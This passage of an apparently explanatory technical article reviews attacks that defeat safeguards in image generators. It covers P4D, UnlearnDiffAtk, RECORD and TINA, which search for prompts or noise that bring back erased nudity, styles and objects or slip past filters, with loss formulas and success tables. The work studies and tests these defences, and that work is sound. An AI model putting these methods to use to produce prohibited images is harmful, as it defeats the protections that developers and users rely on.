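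MMA-Diffusion searches for prompts entirely on the attacker's own computer, so the service can't notice the search. But the search gets no feedback from the real filter, and Midjourney's filter blocked most of MMA-Diffusion's adult prompts. SneakyPrompt gets that feedback by sending the service a series of similar prompts, some of which the service refuses. An operator who keeps records could look for that pattern.

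Researchers still use both methods to test new defences. *PromptGuard* (2025) used a published set of MMA-Diffusion prompts along with new SneakyPrompt ones, and *GuardPaint* (2026) includes both methods among its five attacks. A published set is convenient, but the search that produced it wasn't designed to evade the new defence, so those prompts are easier to stop than a search that adapts to the defence.

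MMA-Diffusion is also limited when the safeguard is inside the generator. Its search uses only the text encoder, while most concept-removal methods change the denoiser instead. After such a change, even a prompt whose embedding perfectly matches that of "a bird on a branch" may produce an empty branch, because the original words would now produce one too. A search for prompts that restore the bird has to use the denoiser as well.

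## How does P4D find prompts that defeat concept removal?

A prompt that gets past a filter reaches a generator that can still draw the prohibited content. After concept removal, a successful prompt has to make the model draw content that the ordinary words no longer produce, and the searcher can't be sure in advance that the model can still draw it.

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzynska and colleagues, 2023) introduced ESD, which fine-tunes a model away from a chosen word. The paper claims that ESD removes concepts permanently and "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". It contrasts ESD with safeguards that act only during image generation, which a user can remove by deleting a few lines of code. ESD can't be undone that way, but P4D tests whether a prompt can still make the model produce the erased concept.

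P4D is short for *Prompting4Debugging*, the 2024 paper in which Chin, Jiang and colleagues present it as a tool for developers who want to test their own models. They released a first version in 2023. The tool needs white-box access to two models, the safeguarded one and an unrestricted one. Chin and colleagues tried it on ESD, on the two strongest settings of SLD (Max and Strong), and on Stable Diffusion with a negative prompt. A negative prompt describes what should not appear. The generator uses its prediction for that description in place of the prediction without a prompt, so the guidance pushes the picture away from that description.

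### Matching the noise predictions

Suppose a developer has erased birds from a model. P4D would look for a prompt that brings them back as follows:

1. The unrestricted model draws a picture from the original prompt, "a bird on a branch".
2. The program compresses the picture into a latent and adds the amount of noise that belongs to some step $t$.
3. The unrestricted model predicts the noise in this latent, given the original prompt. The safeguarded model predicts the noise in the same latent, given a candidate prompt.
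4. The program changes the candidate so that the second prediction comes closer to the first, then repeats the comparison.

The loss is the squared difference between the two predictions:

$$L_{P4D} = \lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t \mid p_t) - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t \mid p_a) \rVert_2^2$$

As in the formula for ESD, $\theta^*$ is the weights of the original model and $\theta$ those of the altered one. The original prompt is $p_t$ (the $t$ means "target", not a step) and the candidate is $p_a$. Only the candidate changes, while both sets of weights stay fixed. If the two models predicted the same noise at every step, they would turn the same starting noise into the same picture. In practice the match is never exact, so the program also generates pictures at intervals and keeps the candidate whose picture is most like the original.

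This loss is nearly the reverse of the one that trains ESD. In the earlier example, the original model predicted 5 at one position without a prompt and 7 with the word for the concept, and ESD trained the altered model to predict 3 for that word. P4D's target is the original 7, so the word now gives an error of $(7 - 3)^2 = 16$. A string for which the altered model predicts 6 gives an error of only 1, so the search selects it over the word.

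Such strings can exist because ESD trains the model on a few chosen words. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the model's noise predictions for one word for nudity and four related words, before and after ESD erased the nudity word. The predictions changed a lot for the erased word and its closest synonym but little for the other three, so much of the model's response to the wider concept remained. The comparison covers only five words and the noisiest step, but it fits P4D's premise that a safeguarded model may still be able to generate a concept after a word for it has been erased.

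### Why the search moves between numbers and tokens

Using MMA-Diffusion's method of choosing tokens in P4D would take a lot of computation, because testing each possible replacement token would require running the denoiser as well as the text encoder.

P4D instead uses PEZ, the search method from *Hard Prompts Made Easy*. A text encoder starts by turning each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A program can adjust these numbers freely, using the gradient to lower the loss. The result is a soft prompt, a set of embeddings that need not belong to any real tokens. Nobody can type a soft prompt into a text box, and it doesn't carry over to models whose embeddings have a different form. The program therefore converts it back to real tokens by projection, replacing each embedding with that of the nearest token in the vocabulary.

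According to *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, a good soft prompt gets much worse if the program projects it only once, at the end. But if the program projects after every step, the search can get stuck. For example, if an embedding were a single number and the only real tokens were at 0 and 1, a search starting at 0 might move 0.2 towards 1 at each step. Rounding after every step would turn 0.2 back into 0, so the search would never leave 0.

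PEZ avoids both problems by keeping two versions of the prompt. It always measures the loss and calculates the gradient on the projected version, which is made of real tokens that a person could type. It then applies the change to the adjustable version, where small steps can add up. In the example, the adjustable version moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where the nearest token switches to 1.

P4D has two variants. P4D-N starts with random tokens, 16 by default, and builds a completely new string. P4D-K keeps the original prompt and inserts an adjustable token after every third token. In "a small bird on a branch", it would add one after "bird" and another after "branch". The result is easier to read than P4D-N's, and it gets longer as the original prompt does.

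Unlike MMA-Diffusion, neither P4D variant has to avoid particular words. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the prompts they found contain sensitive words associated with the target. A word list in front of the safeguarded model could catch those prompts, so P4D measures the weakness of the generator's internal safeguard, not of a whole service.

### Which prompts went into the test

Most of the original prompts came from I2P, the collection released with SLD. Chin and colleagues generated three pictures from each prompt with the safeguarded model and three with the unrestricted one. They kept a prompt only if the safeguarded model produced no prohibited picture and the unrestricted model produced at least one. Of the 854 prompts about nudity, 361 met these conditions for ESD, 204 for SLD-Max, 112 for SLD-Strong and 209 for the negative prompt.

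This selection leaves out harmless prompts and prompts on which the safeguard had already failed. Chin and colleagues' main measure, the failure rate, is the share of the remaining prompts for which an altered version produced at least one prohibited picture out of three. This corresponds to ASR-3 on prompts the safeguard had handled. ESD's rate of 66.58% is about 240 of its 361 selected prompts, or 28% of the original 854. Each safeguard has its own selection of prompts, so small differences between safeguards mean little.

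Three clean pictures don't prove that a prompt is safe. If a prompt gave a prohibited picture on 10% of independent attempts, it would still pass the first test with a probability of

$$0.9^3 \approx 73\%$$

and three further attempts would "defeat" the safeguard 27% of the time without any search. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) examines this problem directly: a prompt that looks safe in a first test may reproduce the erased concept from a different random start. The baselines in P4D's experiment therefore matter a great deal.

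### What the baselines rule out

Chin and colleagues compared P4D with three ways of changing a prompt that involve no search. Random-N is a string of random tokens, Random-K inserts random tokens into the original prompt, and shuffling puts the original words in a random order. These are the failure rates for prompts about nudity:

| Method | ESD | SLD-Max | SLD-Strong | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
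| Random-N | 0.95% | 8.21% | 10.55% | 2.64% |
| Random-K | 14.13% | 22.94% | 23.12% | 18.24% |
| Shuffling | 11.36% | 27.74% | 21.96% | 11.44% |
| P4D-N | 50.65% | 25.67% | 34.03% | 25.44% |
| P4D-K | 47.19% | 38.69% | 37.84% | 20.36% |
| P4D-N or P4D-K | 66.58% | 52.66% | 55.29% | 40.98% |

Random strings defeated ESD in only 0.95% of cases, so ESD does not fail on just any nonsense. P4D-N's strings are also mostly nonsense, so their success must come from the choice of tokens. Shuffling and Random-K, which disturb the original prompt, defeated ESD for only 11% to 14% of prompts, far short of P4D's results. Disturbing the prompt is therefore not enough to explain P4D's success, whether it works by breaking up a phrase the safeguard depends on or by giving the image generator another random try.

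The last row combines two searches, so it allows six pictures per prompt instead of three. The fairest comparisons for ESD are 0.95% against 50.65% for new strings, and 14.13% against 47.19% for inserted tokens.

The evidence that the search helps is weaker for the other safeguards. Shuffling the words beat P4D-N on SLD-Max, and P4D-K was only two points better than random insertions against the negative prompt.

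Two further checks support the result for ESD. Chin and colleagues reran each successful prompt from ten new random starts. On average, about seven of the ten pictures from ESD and more than nine of the ten from SLD-Max were prohibited, so most of these prompts did not depend on a lucky start. People also reviewed the pictures that the automatic classifier had flagged. For ESD, they rejected the flag on 7% of the pictures from P4D-N and 5% of those from P4D-K, compared with 31% for random strings.

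Harmless objects gave similar results. For a version of ESD with French horns removed, random strings succeeded in 0.5% of cases and P4D-N in 63%. But all 200 test cases used the same sentence with different starting noise, so this result covers only one sentence. In the 91 test cases for cars, P4D-N succeeded in 40% and shuffling in 22%.

To find out which parts of the method matter, Chin and colleagues left out the projection in one experiment and used soft prompts directly. This gives the search more freedom, but the failure rate for new strings on ESD fell from 51% to 13%. They don't explain why. Perhaps a free embedding can match the noise predictions at separate steps in ways that don't combine to form a picture.

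Soft prompts can work much better with a different objective. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) used textual inversion, which learns an embedding for a made-up word from example pictures. They tested it on models from which ESD-u, the variant meant for global removal, had erased an object or an art style. The erased concept appeared in 1% of pictures when they used its ordinary name and in 32% when they used the learned embedding.

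Chin and colleagues got only 12% with textual inversion on ESD, but they learned the embedding on the unrestricted model. The original PEZ, which matches a prompt to a picture through CLIP, also reached 12%. A version of PEZ that used only the safeguarded model's noise predictions reached 27%. Chin and colleagues conclude that P4D does better because it uses information from both models. But the unrestricted model may not be essential. UnlearnDiffAtk, which works without one, did slightly better than P4D against ESD when Zhang and colleagues ran both on the same 142 prompts.

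The second model also slows the search. Even so, P4D took 20 to 30 minutes per prompt on two graphics cards, while Advprompt, an older black-box method, took three to five hours. In a small comparison with ten searches for each safeguard, P4D-N succeeded nine times against ESD and Advprompt succeeded once. Against the negative prompt, Advprompt succeeded four times and P4D-N three.

### Information obfuscation

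The table seems to show that SLD-Max resists P4D-N about twice as well as ESD does. Chin and colleagues suspected that this overstated SLD-Max's advantage, because SLD's safeguard might hinder the search for prompts more than it hinders the prompts themselves.

SLD makes a third noise prediction at each step, for a text $S$ that describes unwanted content, and subtracts a safety term $\gamma$ from the ordinary guidance:

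$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t \mid c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t) - \gamma\right]$$

According to *Safe Latent Diffusion*, $\gamma$ is based on the difference between the predictions for $S$ and for no prompt. The program scales this difference at each position and sets it to zero where the prompt does not seem to lead towards unwanted content. With the earlier values of 5, 7 and $s = 3$, ordinary guidance gives $5 + 3 \times (7 - 5) = 11$. If $\gamma$ were 1.5, SLD would give $5 + 3 \times (2 - 1.5) = 6.5$.

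In the main experiment, P4D searched with this safeguard switched on. Chin and colleagues then switched it off during the search and on again for the test, and did the same with the negative prompt:

| Safeguard | P4D-N, on during search | P4D-N, off during search | P4D-K, on during search | P4D-K, off during search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD-Max | 25.67% | 40.98% | 38.69% | 39.11% |
| SLD-Strong | 34.03% | 50.25% | 37.84% | 42.79% |
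| Negative prompt | 25.44% | 27.93% | 20.36% | 32.46% |

All six failure rates rose, by between 0.4 and 16 points. Chin and colleagues call this information obfuscation. They hypothesize that the safeguard restricts the part of the embedding space that the search can explore, so the search misses prompts that would have worked.

With SLD switched off, both sides of P4D's loss use the same model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. The search then looks only for another string that produces nearly the same noise predictions as the original prompt, and the safeguard has no effect on it. As with MMA-Diffusion, a perfect match would not get past SLD, so the successful strings must differ from the original prompt in some way that helps them get past it. They might express the unwanted content more strongly, or they might differ in the features that SLD reacts to. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these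 possibilities.

Chin and colleagues compare their finding with a well-known episode in image classification, where an attacker makes a classifier give the wrong answer by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they stopped the usual attacks by making the gradient missing, random, or too large or small to use. The classifiers could still be fooled, and attacks designed to work around the bad gradients broke six of the seven defences completely and the other one partly.

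It is a warning sign when a black-box attack does better than a white-box one. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so the problem is probably in the white-box search itself. P4D's result fits this pattern, since its search did better when it had no information about the safeguard.

The parallel has limits. Chin and colleagues did not examine the gradients, so they have not shown that the gradients were the problem. Their method also differs from that of Athalye and colleagues, who kept the defence running normally and replaced only its gradient with a usable approximation. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the defence itself during the search, as P4D does by switching it off, their attacks worked much less well or not at all. PEZ is closer to Athalye and colleagues' technique, because it runs the projection normally and ignores it when applying the gradient.

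A developer who runs only one attack can't tell whether a low failure rate means that the safeguard is strong or that the search was poor. With the better search, SLD-Max's failure rate under P4D-N was 41%, no longer far below ESD's 51%.

### From one model to another

Prompts found on ESD transferred well to the other safeguards. Of the prompts P4D-N found on ESD, 95% also defeated SLD-Max and 62% defeated the negative prompt. Only 18% of the prompts found on SLD-Max defeated ESD, so a developer who tested ESD only with those prompts would have overestimated its robustness.

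Only 81% of the prompts found on ESD worked on ordinary Stable Diffusion, although that model had never had the content removed. The rest may depend on peculiarities of ESD's altered weights, and so work only on that model rather than serve as new names for the concept. This can't explain every failure, because only 56% of the prompts found on SLD-Max worked on ordinary Stable Diffusion, and SLD does not alter the weights.

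Chin and colleagues then collected the P4D-K prompts that had defeated all four safeguards and tried them on three other generators. As of March 2024, these were the failure rates:

| Generator | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 8.77% |
| Midjourney | 30.70% |
| SDXL | 56.14% |

The percentages are consistent with 10, 35 and 64 successes out of 114 prompts. DALL-E 3 refused some of the prompts, and most of the pictures it produced contained no nudity. The paper lists all three generators as closed, but SDXL's weights are public. SDXL also shares a text encoder with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which probably helped the prompts work on it. Midjourney's result is more surprising because its model does not belong to the Stable Diffusion family.

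These prompts were the best of a large collection, so a typical P4D prompt would probably do worse. Chin and colleagues also do not report how often the original I2P prompts succeeded on the same services, so it is unclear how much the search contributed.

### The case for publishing the tool

Chin and colleagues published their code and a set of prompts that defeat all four safeguards. They argue that the need for white-box access is no great obstacle, because a developer normally has full access to the model under test. They also argue that searching by hand is too slow to find most weaknesses. They respond to the objection that nobody would type such strange prompts by saying that a model should not produce prohibited content whatever the input.

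"Prompting4Debugging" also shows how a developer could use the results. When the search was rerun with earlier P4D prompts added to the negative prompt, P4D-K's failure rate fell from 20% to 10%, and P4D-N's from 25% to 20%. With the safeguard off during the search, the rates were 23% and 25%.

The tool offers little to someone who already has both models, because that person can use the unrestricted one. The greater risk is that prompts found on open models can also work on a service whose model is secret. Chin and colleagues cite the Midjourney result as evidence of a realistic potential for misuse.

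Researchers have since adopted P4D as a standard test. *FlowErase-RL* applies it to newer flow-matching generators, and *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) includes it among three attacks on models with erased concepts. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that its erasure method, S-GRACE, is effective against P4D, but that CCE, an attack that learns embeddings instead of searching for real tokens, still often succeeds.

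## What does UnlearnDiffAtk show about erased concepts?

Unlike P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk needs only the erased model and a picture of what was supposed to be erased. Zhang and colleagues released it in 2023 and presented it at the computer-vision conference ECCV in 2024. It relies on the fact that diffusion models, besides drawing a picture from a text, can help a program work out which of several texts best fits a picture.

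### A generator that can also classify

*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) describes Diffusion Classifier, a method that uses a denoiser to label images. To decide whether a photograph shows a bird or a butterfly, the program adds noise to it and has the denoiser predict that noise twice, once with the prompt "a bird" and once with "a butterfly". The program chooses the label with the smaller error, because the better caption usually gives a more accurate prediction. The method needs no extra training, but it is slow because the program has to test every label.

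Bayes' rule turns the errors into probabilities:

$$P(c_i \mid x) = \frac{P(c_i)\, P(x \mid c_i)}{\sum_j P(c_j)\, P(x \mid c_j)}$$

The left side is the probability that label $c_i$ is right for the picture $x$. On the right, $P(c_i)$ is the probability of the label before anyone looks at the picture, and $P(x \mid c_i)$ is the probability that the model would produce this picture from that label. If all labels are equally likely beforehand, $P(c_i)$ and $P(c_j)$ cancel.

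A diffusion model gives no exact value for $P(x \mid c)$, but its prediction error offers an approximation. Write $\ell(c)$ for the average squared error of its noise predictions for this picture with the text $c$. Zhang and colleagues treat $P(x \mid c)$ as proportional to $\exp(-\ell(c))$, so that a small error means a high probability. Bayes' rule then becomes

$$P(c_i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\ell(c_i))}{\sum_j \exp(-\ell(c_j))}$$

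If the error is 1 with "a bird" and 2 with "a butterfly", the exponentials are 0.37 and 0.14. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.73 for the bird and 0.27 for the butterfly. Errors of 11 and 12 would give the same probabilities, because only the difference between the errors matters.

### From the best label to an adversarial prompt

The classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. UnlearnDiffAtk starts with a target picture, such as a photograph of a bird, and looks for the prompt $p_a$ to which the erased model gives the highest probability. Dividing the top and bottom of the last formula by $\exp(-\ell(p_a))$ gives

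$$P(p_a \mid x) = \frac{1}{\sum_j \exp\big(\ell(p_a) - \ell(c_j)\big)}$$

The probability is highest when the sum is smallest. But every label $c_j$ in the sum needs its own runs of the denoiser, and it is unclear which labels belong there. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace each term with a larger but simpler one. The exponential curve bends upwards, so its value halfway between two points is never more than the average of its values at those points. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. For the points $2\ell(p_a)$ and $-2\ell(c_j)$, it gives

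$$\exp\big(\ell(p_a) - \ell(c_j)\big) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\exp\big(2\ell(p_a)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\exp\big(-2\ell(c_j)\big)$$

The last term doesn't contain $p_a$, so the search can ignore it. The term before it shrinks whenever $\ell(p_a)$ does. The remaining task is to find the prompt with which the erased model makes the smallest error on the target picture:

$$\min_{p_a}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\,\epsilon}\left[\, \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t \mid p_a) \rVert_2^2 \,\right]$$

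Here $\theta$ is the weights of the erased model and $z_t$ is the noisy latent of the target picture. The formula is the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model, but UnlearnDiffAtk uses it to adjust the prompt while keeping the weights fixed. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* had already suggested using gradients to search for the text that best explains a picture, to avoid testing every label.

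The bound is loose. With errors of 1 and 2, the left side is 0.37 and the right side is 3.70. The simplified objective therefore no longer yields a probability, but the search only has to find the best prompt. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues show that the simplification doesn't change which prompt is best if there are only two labels. The same is true of any fixed list of labels, because each term of the sum is $\exp(\ell(p_a))$ multiplied by a number that the search can't change, so a prompt that lowers $\ell(p_a)$ lowers the whole sum even without Jensen's inequality.

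The simplified objective drops the comparison with other prompts, so a fall in the error doesn't show whether the new prompt fits the picture better than "an empty branch" would. The error also covers the whole picture, so a prompt could lower it by matching the background. Zhang and colleagues therefore use separate image classifiers to check whether the erased concept has come back.

### Why one model is enough

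P4D searches for a match to the unrestricted model's noise prediction, so that model has to run throughout the search. UnlearnDiffAtk instead uses the true noise, which is already known because the program added it to the target picture. That picture supplies the information about what a bird looks like.

In the main experiments, however, the target pictures came from ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same unrestricted model that P4D uses. Zhang and colleagues checked whether this mattered by repeating some tests with pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. The success rate against ESD fell from 76% to 74% for nudity, rose from 32% to 34% for Van Gogh's style, and stayed at 60% for churches. A few trials with pictures from the internet also worked. The method therefore requires a suitable picture, which a developer can choose in advance, but the picture doesn't have to come from a particular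 model.

### Results for nudity, violence and illegal activity

UnlearnDiffAtk keeps the original prompt and places three to five new tokens before it. Like P4D, it requires white-box access, converts adjustable embeddings into real tokens, and doesn't have to avoid any words.

The prompts for this part came from I2P. Zhang and colleagues kept each prompt's original random start and guidance strength, and tested three safeguards. ESD and SLD-Max are familiar from the P4D experiments. The third, *Forget-Me-Not* (2023), or FMN, fine-tunes the model to pay less attention to the unwanted concept. These are the attack success rates:

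| Content and safeguard | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity (142 prompts), ESD | 20.42% | 69.71% | 76.05% |
| Nudity, FMN | 88.03% | 97.89% | 97.89% |
| Nudity, SLD-Max | 33.10% | 77.46% | 82.39% |
| Violence (756 prompts), ESD | 27.12% | 80.56% | 80.82% |
| Violence, FMN | 43.39% | 85.85% | 84.13% |
| Violence, SLD-Max | 22.93% | 62.43% | 62.57% |
| Illegal activity (727 prompts), ESD | 30.99% | 85.83% | 85.01% |
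| Illegal activity, FMN | 32.83% | 88.03% | 86.66% |
| Illegal activity, SLD-Max | 27.78% | 81.98% | 82.81% |

In the first row, ESD failed on 29 of the 142 prompts without any attack, on 99 under P4D and on 108 under UnlearnDiffAtk. The attack rates include prompts that needed no attack, so of the 113 prompts that ESD had handled correctly, P4D defeated 70 (62%) and UnlearnDiffAtk 79 (70%). FMN's 98% failure rate for nudity shows little about either attack, since FMN already failed on 88% of the prompts without one. Zhang and colleagues write that they first confirmed that the erased models could not produce the unwanted pictures from the original prompts, but this is hard to reconcile with the "no attack" column.

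UnlearnDiffAtk's lead over P4D is small. It did better in five of the nine rows, worse in three and tied in one, and the gap exceeded two percentage points only for nudity with ESD and SLD-Max. The ESD gap for nudity was nine prompts, and two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time if their results came from independent samples. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the ESD nudity test with additions of three to nine tokens. UnlearnDiffAtk led by up to 8 points at six of the seven lengths and tied at the other, which suggests a modest but real advantage.

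The gain in speed is clearer. UnlearnDiffAtk took an average of 26.29 minutes to attack one I2P prompt on one graphics card, about 24% less than P4D's 34.70 minutes. Dropping the unrestricted model doesn't halve the time, probably because P4D only needs predictions from it, whereas both methods have to calculate gradients through the erased model.

### Results for styles and objects

Zhang and colleagues used 50 prompts each for Van Gogh's style and for everyday objects. They checked the Van Gogh pictures with a classifier that covers 129 painting styles. Under the "top 1" measure, a picture counts only if the classifier ranks Van Gogh first, and under "top 3" if it ranks him among the first three. They checked the object pictures with a standard object classifier.

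| Erased thing | ESD: no attack | ESD: P4D | ESD: UnlearnDiffAtk | FMN: no attack | FMN: P4D | FMN: UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style, top 1 | 2% | 30% | 32% | 10% | 54% | 56% |
| Van Gogh's style, top 3 | 16% | 78% | 76% | 32% | 90% | 90% |
| Church | 14% | 56% | 60% | 52% | 98% | 96% |
| Parachute | 4% | 48% | 54% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| Tench, a freshwater fish | 2% | 28% | 36% | 42% | 96% | 100% |
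| Garbage truck | 2% | 20% | 24% | 40% | 98% | 98% |

ESD resisted the attack much better for objects than for nudity or violence. It drew a garbage truck for only 12 of the 50 prompts. This may be because a garbage truck is a narrow concept with few names, while violence includes many scenes that the words chosen for ESD may not cover. With FMN, the attack brought back almost every erased object.

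For Van Gogh's style, the results depend mainly on the measure. ESD's failure rate under UnlearnDiffAtk is 32% by "top 1" and 76% by "top 3". Zhang and colleagues consider "top 1" too strict, because some pictures that narrowly miss it look clearly like Van Gogh. But "top 3" may be too generous. AC, another method in the test, retrains the model to replace a concept with a more general one. Even without an attack, its failure rate was 52% by "top 3", compared with 12% by "top 1". Many of those pictures may have resembled other paintings of the period rather than Van Gogh's.

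UCE edits the cross-attention weights with a direct formula. By the stricter measure, a model edited this way produced Van Gogh's style for 62% of the prompts before any attack and for 94% under UnlearnDiffAtk.

### How much does the search contribute?

Zhang and colleagues also put random tokens in front of the nudity prompts, with as many tries as the search has steps. ESD failed on 82 of the 142 prompts (57.75%), compared with 29 when nothing was added and 108 with the search. Random text therefore accounts for 53 of the 79 extra failures, and choosing the tokens by search accounts for the other 26.

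Chin and colleagues found a much larger difference between random tokens and a search, but they allowed only three pictures per prompt, while here each prompt had 40 chances. The 82 successes fit the observation that ESD removes nudity unevenly, so that for many prompts almost any disturbance brings it back.

A second comparison, with new random starts instead of new text, gave a rate of 14.01%. The gap between this and 57.75% does not by itself show that the text matters more than luck, because Zhang and colleagues calculated the two figures differently. The 14.01% is the average share of pictures that were prohibited, so it corresponds to a single attempt. The 57.75% apparently includes every prompt for which at least one version worked, since it equals a whole number of prompts. The share of prompts that would give at least one prohibited picture in 40 ordinary attempts must be higher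 than 14%, and possibly much higher.

An independent test gave very different results. Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, compared UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D with their own method, RECORD. It uses P4D's objective, but changes one token at a time and keeps a change only if it improves the match with the unrestricted model. For each case they used a single target phrase, let every method build a string of 64 tokens, and judged 500 pictures with a diffusion classifier. These are some of the results for ESD:

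| Erased thing | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | RECORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 3.4% | 6.6% | 5.4% | 64.0% |
| Church | 20.2% | 24.6% | 4.8% | 75.2% |
| Parachute | 0.8% | 11.6% | 2.4% | 44.6% |
| Nudity | 49.2% | 37.6% | 19.2% | 70.6% |

For churches and nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk's strings did worse than the plain phrase. A difference in set-up explains at least part of this. Zhang and colleagues fitted a short addition to one prompt, one target picture and one random start, and tested it in that same case. Beerens and colleagues required a long string that works as a general name for the concept. UnlearnDiffAtk's high success rates therefore mean that some small change defeats the erasure for most prompts, not that the method finds a reliable new word for the erased concept.

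### Suppressed or deleted?

Five tokens carry very little information. With CLIP's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, they amount to

$$5 \times \log_2 49{,}152 \approx 78 \text{ bits}$$

or about as much as ten typed characters take up in a computer's memory. No one could explain what a church looks like in so little space. If adding such a string makes an erased model draw one, the shapes of walls, windows and towers must come from the model's weights. Even RECORD's 64 tokens hold only about 1,000 bits, far less than a picture.

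Beerens and colleagues conclude that the term "unlearning" is misleading. In their view, erasure trains a model to suppress a behaviour under ordinary prompts, but the weights still contain information from the unwanted pictures. They think this could matter for copyright law. If an artist demands the removal of their work, a model that no longer responds to the artist's name may still contain what it learned from the paintings.

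The RECORD paper's results don't fully support its broader claim that all erased models are vulnerable to text. Against Scissorhands, which resets the weights most closely connected with a concept and then retrains the model, RECORD produced churches in 8.6% of pictures, parachutes in 2% and garbage trucks in 1%, compared with 9.2% for garbage trucks without an attack.

Papers on erasure methods also differ in what they say erasure does. *Forget-Me-Not* defines forgetting as "the disentanglement of concept prompts and visual contents", which leaves the model's ability to draw as intact as possible. A method can meet that definition even if the visual content remains in the weights, but it fails if a prompt can bring that content back. Gandikota and colleagues claimed that ESD removes concepts permanently.

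Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways erasure could work. In guidance-based avoidance, the model keeps its knowledge of a concept but steers away from drawing it when prompted. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept under any circumstances. To tell the two apart, the researchers ran several tests on seven erased versions of Stable Diffusion, for ten objects and three art styles. One test was UnlearnDiffAtk, and another used an embedding learned from example pictures. In a third, the original model carried out the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model finished the picture.

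| Erasure method | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned embedding | Finishing a picture | Unrelated things drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 26.8% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 21.0% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 16.6% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 7.2% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| Task vector | 10.3% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 3.7% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 6.5% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

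The first three columns give the share of pictures in which the erased concept appeared. RECE, which repeatedly searches for embeddings that would revive a concept and edits them away, did well against UnlearnDiffAtk, but a learned embedding brought the concept back in more than half of the pictures. A low rate under UnlearnDiffAtk may therefore simply mean that the search found no suitable tokens.

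The best candidates for real deletion are gradient ascent, which trains the model to make larger errors on pictures of the concept, and the task vector, which trains a model to draw the concept more often and then changes the weights in the opposite direction. The resulting models did poorly on unrelated things, so both methods seem to have destroyed more than the target. When prompted for the erased concept, these models also tended to draw one consistent replacement, while ESD's pictures varied. Lu and colleagues expected this difference because a model that still follows the prompt but can't draw the concept should draw the closest one instead.

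An obvious weakness of the picture-finishing test is that the unfinished picture already contains traces of the concept. Models treated with gradient ascent completed only 3.2% of the same unfinished pictures as the erased thing, so the traces alone are not enough to bring the concept back. But Lu and colleagues also found that extra noise during generation sometimes revived a concept in models treated with gradient ascent or STEREO after the optimised prompts had failed.

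### Bringing a picture back without words

If erasure only cuts the link between words and pictures, a model should still be able to draw the erased concept without any words. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) tested this by looking for starting noise that would lead a model to draw the concept it was supposed to have erased. Such noise existed for every erasure method studied, and it was not especially unusual. The paper concludes that in some cases the models had erased a concept "via a text proxy but did not actually forget it".

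*TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, CVPR 2026) takes the same idea further. It starts with a picture of the erased concept and runs the denoising steps in reverse, with an empty prompt, to find a starting noise. The erased model then generates a picture from that noise. When the steps are reversed in the usual way, small errors add up until the erased concept is lost, so TINA corrects each step before taking the next.

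TINA succeeded against models that had resisted UnlearnDiffAtk. Two of these, AdvUnlearn and STEREO, include adversarial prompts or embeddings in their training. Xiang and colleagues described the result as proof that current methods merely obscure concepts.

Five months later, the same team found a serious flaw in this argument. For Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, the test case was a denoiser with random weights, which had never learned anything. The original TINA still "recovered" Van Gogh's style from it in 60% of cases and a celebrity's face in 88%. A new version, TINA+, rejects paths on which the numbers in the latent become much smaller than they should be at that stage of diffusion. These are the success rates:

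| Model | UnlearnDiffAtk | TINA | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity erased with ESD | 76% | 82% | 86% |
| Nudity erased with AdvUnlearn | 23% | 79% | 92% |
| Nudity erased with STEREO | 25% | 81% | 97% |
| Van Gogh's style erased with ESD | 32% | 70% | 60% |
| Van Gogh's style erased with AdvUnlearn | 2% | 70% | 68% |
| Van Gogh's style erased with STEREO | 0% | 44% | 46% |
| Random weights, Van Gogh's style | not tested | 60% | 0% |
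| Random weights, a celebrity | not tested | 88% | 0% |

The original TINA found Van Gogh's style in an untrained network more often than in the model treated with STEREO, so its results for style are not evidence that erased models retain anything. The reason is probably that the starting noise can hold so much information. A string of five tokens holds 78 bits, but the noise consists of thousands of numbers, and a program that adjusts all of them can encode much of the picture in the noise itself.

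TINA+ passes both controls, so its successes are better evidence. Its success rate across eight erasure methods averaged 92% for nudity and 67% for Van Gogh's style. It also worked on PixArt, which, like many newer generators, uses a transformer as its denoiser. After ESD erased parachutes from PixArt, ordinary prompts produced none, but TINA+ recovered them in 42 of 50 cases.

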